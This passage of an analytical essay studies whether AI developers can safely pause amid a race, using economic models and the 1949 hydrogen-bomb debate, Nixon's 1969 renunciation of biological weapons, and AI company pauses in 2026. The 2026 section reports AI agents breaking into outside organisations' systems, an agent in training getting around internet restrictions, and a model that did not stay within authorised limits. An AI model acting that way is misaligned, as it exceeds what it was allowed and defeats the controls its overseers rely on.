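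Firms can fail to stop racing if they are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops first loses ground, and remains exposed to disaster, until its rival notices. If noticing takes long enough on average, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. The less patient the firms are, the shorter this delay needs to be. Suppose advancing raises a firm's profit by 10% a year and lowers its rival's by 4%, and the rate of disaster is 12% a year. By the paper's equations, if firms discount future profits at 5% a year, racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average delay is over 12 years. At a discount rate of 30%, a two-year delay is enough.

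If monitoring is fast enough and profits meet some further conditions, the firms always stop eventually. They may still go too far, because each would like the other to stop first and may wait to confirm that it has. The expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

Distrust can do as much damage as slow news. Fudenberg and Koh suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. If trust is intermediate, they may stop immediately or race forever, depending on what each expects. If trust is high, the chance that two reasonable firms race forever is small, and it falls roughly with the square of the probability that a rival is the type that never stops.

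Faster monitoring doesn't always help at intermediate levels of trust. It reduces what a developer loses by stopping first, but also what it loses by waiting to see whether its rival has stopped. A moderate improvement can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once, and a larger one can restore it.

Nobody in *Racing to Ruin* can restart, so its model is of little use for judging a threat to resume. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, firms can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed pace below the firms' maximum speed. Disaster is possible whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. The paper compares racing at full speed with "pacing", in which firms that are level advance only as fast as the threshold.

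If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium among strategies that depend on the firms' current positions. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, either can be an equilibrium. Faster progress in safety and more patient firms favour pacing. Suppose profits would grow by 5% a year if both firms raced, and safety advances at 60% of full speed, so that profits would grow by 3% if both paced. If the rate of disaster is constant above the threshold, both firms do better by pacing when that rate exceeds 2% a year. But a rate just over 2% may not rule out racing, because each firm is still tempted by the profit from pulling ahead alone.

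Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind keeps racing until it draws level, while the leader may pause until either safety or the follower catches up. The leader's restraint therefore doesn't slow the follower at first, and the leader may have to give up its lead before both slow down. Like *Racing to Ruin*, the model has no spillovers, so the leader's pause doesn't deprive the follower of any help.

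*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also finds that pacing is harder to sustain when progress is hidden. A firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before its rival responds if its new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. A leader can still keep secret how its systems work while letting outsiders check how fast it is advancing. The AI Futures Project's plan relies partly on such checks, with inspectors counting chips and auditing data centres. A leader that also hides its pace may slow a copyist, but it gives a worried rival no evidence that stopping would be safe.

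### Competition law

Companies that agree to pause together may be breaking competition law. US antitrust law can treat an agreement between competitors to limit output or delay products as an illegal restraint of trade, and a safety motive may not excuse it. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because price competition would lead to unsafe work. A company that pauses on its own runs much less legal risk, but if it publicly offers to pause on condition that its competitors do the same, regulators could see an invitation to collude. Companies can lobby together for a law that binds every developer, which they could follow without a private agreement. Critics cited in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* worry that government intervention would mainly protect established firms and their profits.

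## Three times a leader held back, or considered it

Leaders in technology races rarely hold back for safety, so there is little history to check the models against. Three cases come closest. In 1949, scientific advisers urged the US government not to develop the hydrogen bomb, but President Harry Truman overruled them. In 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work for a few weeks after security incidents.

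### The advice of 1949

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei (fission). A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to set off fusion, in which light nuclei, such as those of the hydrogen isotope deuterium, join. In 1949 nobody knew how to build one. American physicists had studied the theory for seven years, concentrating on a design by Edward Teller called the Super, in which a fission bomb would ignite a cylinder of liquid deuterium. Adding more deuterium would make the explosion bigger, with no obvious limit.

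That August the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, ending the American monopoly. Teller, several other physicists and Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to respond with a crash programme to build the Super. Their side's overtaking argument was much the same as today's. As Herbert York recounts in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), supporters of the programme argued that the Soviet Union would get the weapon sooner or later, so American restraint would mean becoming a second-class power at best and would amount to surrender at worst.

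The commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Eight of the nine advisers met at the end of October. They estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). But all eight hoped the world could avoid the weapon, and they agreed that an all-out American programme would be wrong at that time.

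They disagreed about what the United States should promise. A majority of six, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the Super. Their main reason was moral, since a bomb of that size would be useful mostly for killing civilians and might become "a weapon of genocide". They also argued that the Soviet Union was not certain to succeed within a decade, and that American work on the weapon would not deter it from trying. They thought coming second would be tolerable, because if the Soviet Union did build and use the weapon, the United States could do comparable damage with its large stock of atomic bombs.

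The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, preferred to invite all nations to pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought that even without inspectors, physical evidence would very probably reveal another country's program once it led to a test, and that the United States could respond to a violation with its atomic bombs.

The committee proposed a narrow restraint. In the same report, it recommended studying how to produce more fissile material, asked for more work on battlefield atomic weapons, and strongly supported the "booster", a fission bomb made more efficient by a small amount of fusion. If Truman had accepted the advice, American designers would have given up the Super but continued to learn about fusion.

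Truman did not accept it. On 31 January 1950 he directed the commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, including the "so-called hydrogen or superbomb" (quoted in Goncharov, 1997, *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union*). A second directive, for an all-out programme, followed six weeks later. Between the two, the public learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory until 1946, had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, conclude that his case definitely influenced the second directive. According to an essay in *The New York Review of Books*, neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative, and the two may have missed a great opportunity for arms control.

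Truman went ahead, so the case can't show how the Soviet Union would have responded to American restraint. It is still good evidence of how much a follower needed the leader, because historians have records from both programmes.

### What the Soviet Union already had

The main tests followed one another quickly.

| Date | Event | Explosive yield |
|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | The US tests Mike, the first true hydrogen bomb, too heavy to use as a weapon | 10 megatons |
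| November 1952 | The US tests King, a very large fission bomb | 0.5 megatons |
| August 1953 | The Soviet Union tests the "layer cake", a bomb with some fusion | 0.4 megatons |
| March 1954 | The US tests Bravo, a design that aircraft could carry | 15 megatons |
| November 1955 | The Soviet Union tests its first true hydrogen bomb | 1.6 megatons |

Soviet interest in fusion began partly with news from the West. By September 1945 Soviet intelligence had a description of the Super. It included data on tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, that nobody published for another three and a half years. The next month, the London *Times* reported a physicist's claim that it was already possible to make a bomb a hundred times as powerful as those used against Japan. According to Goncharov, who worked at the Russian Federal Nuclear Center, such reports unnerved the directors of the Soviet atomic project.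 They sent an envoy to consult the physicist Niels Bohr, who told him that a superbomb made of some new substance was "unreal". Bohr didn't fully convince them, but his answer strengthened their view that they should concentrate on the atomic bomb. A small team of Soviet theorists began studying fusion in June 1946.

By 1949 Soviet scientists had two useful ideas that were not part of the Super. One was to arrange fusion fuel and uranium in alternating layers, which gave the layer cake its name. The other was to use lithium deuteride as the fuel, a solid that is much easier to handle than liquid deuterium. Teller had suggested both in secret reports of 1946 and 1947, after Fuchs had left Los Alamos. York says that both governments began high-priority programmes at about the same time, between late 1949 and early 1950. Those dates are too close to show whether the Soviet government was reacting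 to Truman. But Soviet scientists had been working on fusion for more than three years by then, so on this evidence the Soviet Union was an independent developer, and an American renunciation would probably not have kept it out.

The Soviet Union had also received a great deal of stolen information, much of which was wrong. In 1950, new American calculations showed that the Super would need enormous amounts of tritium. A reactor that made one kilogram of tritium could have made about 70 kilograms of plutonium instead, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. The calculations also suggested that even if the deuterium ignited, the reaction would probably die out. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, wrote in a secret history in 1952 that every important point of the 1946 programme had been wrong. He added that Soviet scientists would have wasted a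 lot of effort if they had relied on what Fuchs told them. They did pursue their own version of the Super, called the Tube, alongside the layer cake. Copying a leader can therefore waste a follower's effort if the leader's approach is wrong.

Fuchs also passed on a better idea, an igniter for the Super that he and the mathematician John von Neumann had designed in the spring of 1946. In their design, radiation from a fission bomb would compress the fusion fuel. Five years later, radiation compression became the basis of the successful American design. Teller argued in 1952 that this made Fuchs's information valuable, but the Soviet designers had put the scheme aside as too complicated, without analysing it. The Americans did not see its full importance until 1951 either. As the theory of absorptive capacity predicts, a follower can have the decisive piece of knowledge for years and gain nothing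 from it until its own research is advanced enough to show why it matters.

### York's estimate of what restraint would have cost

York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, worked out what might have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored the American example and tested the layer cake in August 1953, as it did. American scientists would have detected fusion in the fallout at once, and the government would have begun its own crash programme.

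The United States took almost three years from Truman's first directive to develop a true hydrogen bomb. York thinks the same work would have gone at least as fast after 1953, because American scientists would have had results from the booster tests and much better computers. He therefore estimates that the first American hydrogen bomb would have come between September 1955 and April 1956.

York is less sure about the Soviet date, so he gives two versions. In the one he considers most probable, the Soviet Union takes longer than it did because it has no Mike test to learn from. In what he calls the worst plausible version, it takes no longer.

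| | First American hydrogen bomb | First Soviet hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| Restraint, most probable | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| Restraint, worst plausible | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the worst case, the United States would have been at most five months behind. York argues that this gap would not have mattered, since a country typically needs several years to turn a successful prototype into a large arsenal, and the United States had more production capacity. In the meantime, it would have had its large stock of fission bombs and the half-megaton King.

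York also sees a chance, though well below even, of a much better outcome. If restraint had delayed the hydrogen bomb's invention until Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were in power, they might have agreed to limit it, because both took arms control more seriously than their predecessors had. York thinks this chance was worth some risk.

The argument depends on the leader being able to see when its rival advanced, restart with better tools than it had when it stopped, and survive being second for a while. These three conditions also matter in the models of a halted leader. The first clearly held. By September 1953 an American panel had worked out from the fallout that the layer cake used enriched uranium and a substantial amount of fusion, but was not a true hydrogen bomb.

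York's assumption about how fast the Americans could have restarted is less certain. The successful design combined an idea from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam with one from Teller, who was building on a device that Los Alamos was preparing for a 1951 test. Bethe attributed the discovery to a series of accidents, and thought that the failure of the Super would have led nearly every scientist to give up. Without a crash programme in 1950, those accidents might have happened later or not at all. If the American bomb had come two years after York's latest date, the Soviet Union would have been the only country with a hydrogen bomb for about two and a half years. The case for restraint would then depend entirely on the claim that fission bombs were enough to deter an attack. That claim seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about Soviet leaders that the test dates can't confirm.

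### Did the 1952 test give the design away?

York's more hopeful version also assumes that the Mike test helped Soviet designers, which historians dispute.

Fusion fuel burns much better at very high density, but chemical explosives are too weak to compress it well. In the Teller–Ulam design, a fission bomb sits at one end of a heavy case, and its radiation compresses a separate capsule of fusion fuel at the other. The resulting explosion produces an extremely dense burst of neutrons. Heavy atoms in the bomb absorb many of them at once and turn into isotopes that hardly exist in nature. Scientists found two new elements, einsteinium and fermium, in the debris from Mike.

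Hirsch and Mathews argue that this debris may have given away the secret. Bethe told them that a competent group could have worked out from the isotopes that the fuel had been highly compressed, which he called the "key to the whole business". The first true Soviet hydrogen bomb came three years after Mike, and Bethe thought this was about as long as Soviet scientists would have needed to analyse the debris and build a weapon. He admitted that he could not prove this had happened. York also thinks that the debris may have helped.

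The best evidence for their argument comes from Britain. Bethe said that British scientists told him in 1960 that they had discovered the compression principle by studying debris the United States had given them from the Soviet test of 1955. If he remembered correctly, a skilled follower can learn a design from fallout. But fallout doesn't seem to be decisive. France had fission bombs well before China but took much longer to build a hydrogen bomb, and Bethe had no explanation for China's speed.

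Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, use documents from Soviet archives to argue that Soviet scientists found the design themselves. After August 1953 they tried to build a "layer cake" bomb of a megaton or more. But it had to fit inside an aircraft, and at that size chemical explosives could not compress all the layers well enough. In January 1954 Andrei Sakharov and Yakov Zel'dovich wrote a short memo proposing to compress the layer cake with a fission bomb instead. Their sketch shows a heavy box with an atomic bomb at one end and what appears to be a layer cake at the other. The Soviet scientists could plausibly have reached the same principle this way, from a different starting point.

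Nothing in the documents suggests that the Soviet scientists knew how American weapons worked. Even after their own two-stage design had succeeded, they were unsure whether the American bombs used the same principle. Wellerstein and Geist add that the Soviet security services would probably have said so by now if they had obtained the design, because the revelation would have discredited Sakharov after he became a dissident. Soviet scientists later claimed they had bungled their attempt to analyse American fallout.

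Goncharov says that espionage helped early Soviet work on igniting fusion but that Soviet scientists developed many of the important ideas independently. As a Russian weapons scientist, he had a professional interest in that conclusion, and the Russian weapons establishment has released only part of its records. The documents are still better evidence than an inference from dates, and they make it unlikely that either spies or fallout supplied the finished design.

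They don't rule out the simpler kind of help that York describes. Soviet designers knew from a ten-megaton explosion that a much better kind of bomb was possible, even if they learned nothing about how it worked. Nobody can say how long they would have kept trying to enlarge the layer cake without that knowledge.

The United States could have withheld this news even after Truman's decision. In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had led American science during the war, urged the government to postpone the Mike test and first seek an agreement with the Soviet Union to stop testing hydrogen bombs. He thought such an agreement would enforce itself, because both sides would immediately know about any violation. The United States would have kept its design without giving the Soviet Union the debris or proof that the design worked. This would have resembled an AI developer finishing a model and keeping it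 private, except that violations would have been easier to detect, since nobody could secretly test a hydrogen bomb of that size.

### Biological weapons after 1969

Nixon's decision is a better example of unilateral restraint because he went through with it. On 25 November 1969 he announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and his administration destroyed its stock and closed the programme. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons, followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it too, but then secretly ran what the online essay *The Tragedy of the Einstein Letter and the Gaither Report* calls the largest biological weapons programme in history.

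The American renunciation took little help away from the Soviet programme. Soviet scientists had worked on biological weapons for decades, so they did not need an American programme to start. Nixon's decision ended largely secret weapons research, but it didn't stop American universities from publishing their work on genetics. If Soviet weapons scientists depended on American knowledge at all, they probably depended mostly on that open research. The case is therefore a poor test of the copying argument, though a better one of whether a rival will follow a good example.

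The Soviet Union did not follow it. According to *The Tragedy of the Einstein Letter and the Gaither Report*, Soviet leaders cheated on the convention at least partly because they believed that the United States was ahead in genetics and assumed that it would cheat too. The essay cites no source for this claim, so it is best treated as a hypothesis. Soviet leaders might also have cheated because they saw a chance to gain an advantage without being caught. The convention had no inspection system, and a country can hide biological weapons work in ordinary-looking laboratories.

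The two explanations have opposite implications for a leader considering restraint. If Soviet leaders acted out of fear, they were in something like the coordination game described earlier, and better proof that the American programme had closed might have persuaded them to close theirs. If they wanted an advantage, they were closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and such proof would have made cheating more attractive. Either motive could have led them to sign the convention and then break it. Internal Soviet records about American compliance would be better evidence of their motive, especially if they showed whether officials changed their plans in response to new intelligence.

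Americans misread Soviet restraint in a similar way. The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile in 1957 but, according to the same essay, decided in 1958 not to build many. Khrushchev hid this by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred by 1960 or 1961, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four missiles, against about 40 American ones. The essay suggests that the American programme brought large missile forces forward by around five years, but this is a guess about what would have happened otherwise. The estimate of four missiles is more useful here because it shows that a rival can race against a developer that has already stopped.

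Fermi and Rabi could be more optimistic about restraint on hydrogen bombs than anyone could reasonably be about restraint on biological weapons, perhaps because it was easier to verify. They expected to detect Soviet tests, so they did not need to trust the Soviet government. After 1972, neither side had a comparable way to check the other's laboratories.

The Soviet Union did not match Nixon's restraint, but that doesn't prove the restraint was a mistake. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so being overtaken in biological weapons did it less harm than it otherwise would have. The majority on Oppenheimer's committee had made the same point about the Super. A leader can accept the risk of holding back alone in one technology if it has another way to protect itself.

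### AI companies in 2026

Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pause pledge shows what it expected rivals to do if it paused. It is only indirect evidence of what they would have done, because it gave them no new pause to respond to.

The first pauses came that summer. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies' systems, chief executive Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had halted one kind of training for two weeks: reinforcement learning for models close to deployment. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks and stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities.

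Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later. The following Sunday, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes his warning alongside OpenAI's announcement that it had built an automated "research intern".

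A rival did match one commitment that month. The news agency ANI reports that on 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to pace its progress and promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Altman agreed with the call and promised to do the same at OpenAI. But a company can let evaluators in and still develop AI as fast as before, so Altman had promised oversight without promising to slow down. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, but pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

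OpenAI stopped again in late September, after an agent in training got around the company's internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India reports that OpenAI paused all other training and use of its most capable models that involved software tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with access restricted at first.

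Companies prepare a launch months in advance, so the fact that rivals kept releasing models after these events doesn't prove that they ignore restraint. Anthropic could not have trained and tested Opus 5.5 in response to an incident at OpenAI two days earlier, and Google had almost certainly planned Argon before OpenAI shelved its model. A rival's response would appear first in its budgets and research plans, and only much later in its public releases.

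It is no safer to conclude that the companies persuaded one another to be careful, because Anthropic had its own reason to stop. In late July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during faulty security tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. When the same kind of incident alarms two companies, both may pause even if neither cares what the other does. People in the laboratory games described earlier tended to follow their opponent's last move, but the experimenters could rule out an outside event that had prompted both players.

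The companies also do much of their work in private. Axios reports that on 8 September OpenAI announced a proof of one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous unsolved math problems. The proof came from an unreleased model stronger than Astra. OpenAI must have trained this model before or during the weeks when the public knew mainly about its pause. Outsiders can't tell how much of OpenAI's research stopped, and they know even less about whether Google or xAI changed their internal plans in response to the pause.

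Even a complete halt would have been too short to have a measurable effect. In the earlier example of a follower six months behind, a two-week halt would slow the follower by only about 6%. Published estimates of a single Chinese model's lag range from four to seven months, so they are too imprecise to show a change that small. In this case the follower also had Anthropic's and Google's models to learn from, so it might not have slowed at all.

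A company's public support for "pacing" is weak evidence of what it would do while a rival was stopped. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reports that he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in several states that would require outside audits. A company may, however, sincerely want a common rule and still oppose a particular bill.

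Governments face the same uncertainty. On 8 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter. His argument is close to the case for the Super in 1949. York answered that case without assuming that the Soviet Union would stop too. He asked how far ahead the Soviets could get before the United States noticed and restarted, and what they could do with the lead. The short pauses of 2026 provide almost no evidence on either question for AI.

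Anthropic's November pause is somewhat closer to a useful test, because its six-week delay to early training gives outsiders a clear period to study. They would still need to know what rivals had planned beforehand. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could help, if their terms allowed it, by recording how much computing power each company gave to research before, during and after another's pause. If a rival moved computing power into research when the pause began, and no incident or launch of its own explained the change, that would be much better evidence than a release date.

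The same questions produce different answers in the three cases.

| Question | Hydrogen bomb | Biological weapons | AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the leader hold back? | Nothing, because Truman rejected the advice | Its weapons and the programme that made them | Some training for a few weeks, and several releases |
| What did rivals already have? | Their own research, and stolen details of a failed design | Their own programme, and access to published biology | Their own research, and models almost ready to launch |
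| What did they do next? | Tested a true hydrogen bomb three years after the US | Signed a ban and secretly broke it | Kept launching models, while some paused or delayed others |
| Could they check on the leader? | Yes, once it tested a weapon | Hardly at all | Only through releases and the company's own statements |
| What remains unknown? | How the Soviet Union would have answered restraint | Whether fear or opportunity drove the Soviet programme | Whether any rival changed its plans because of a pause |
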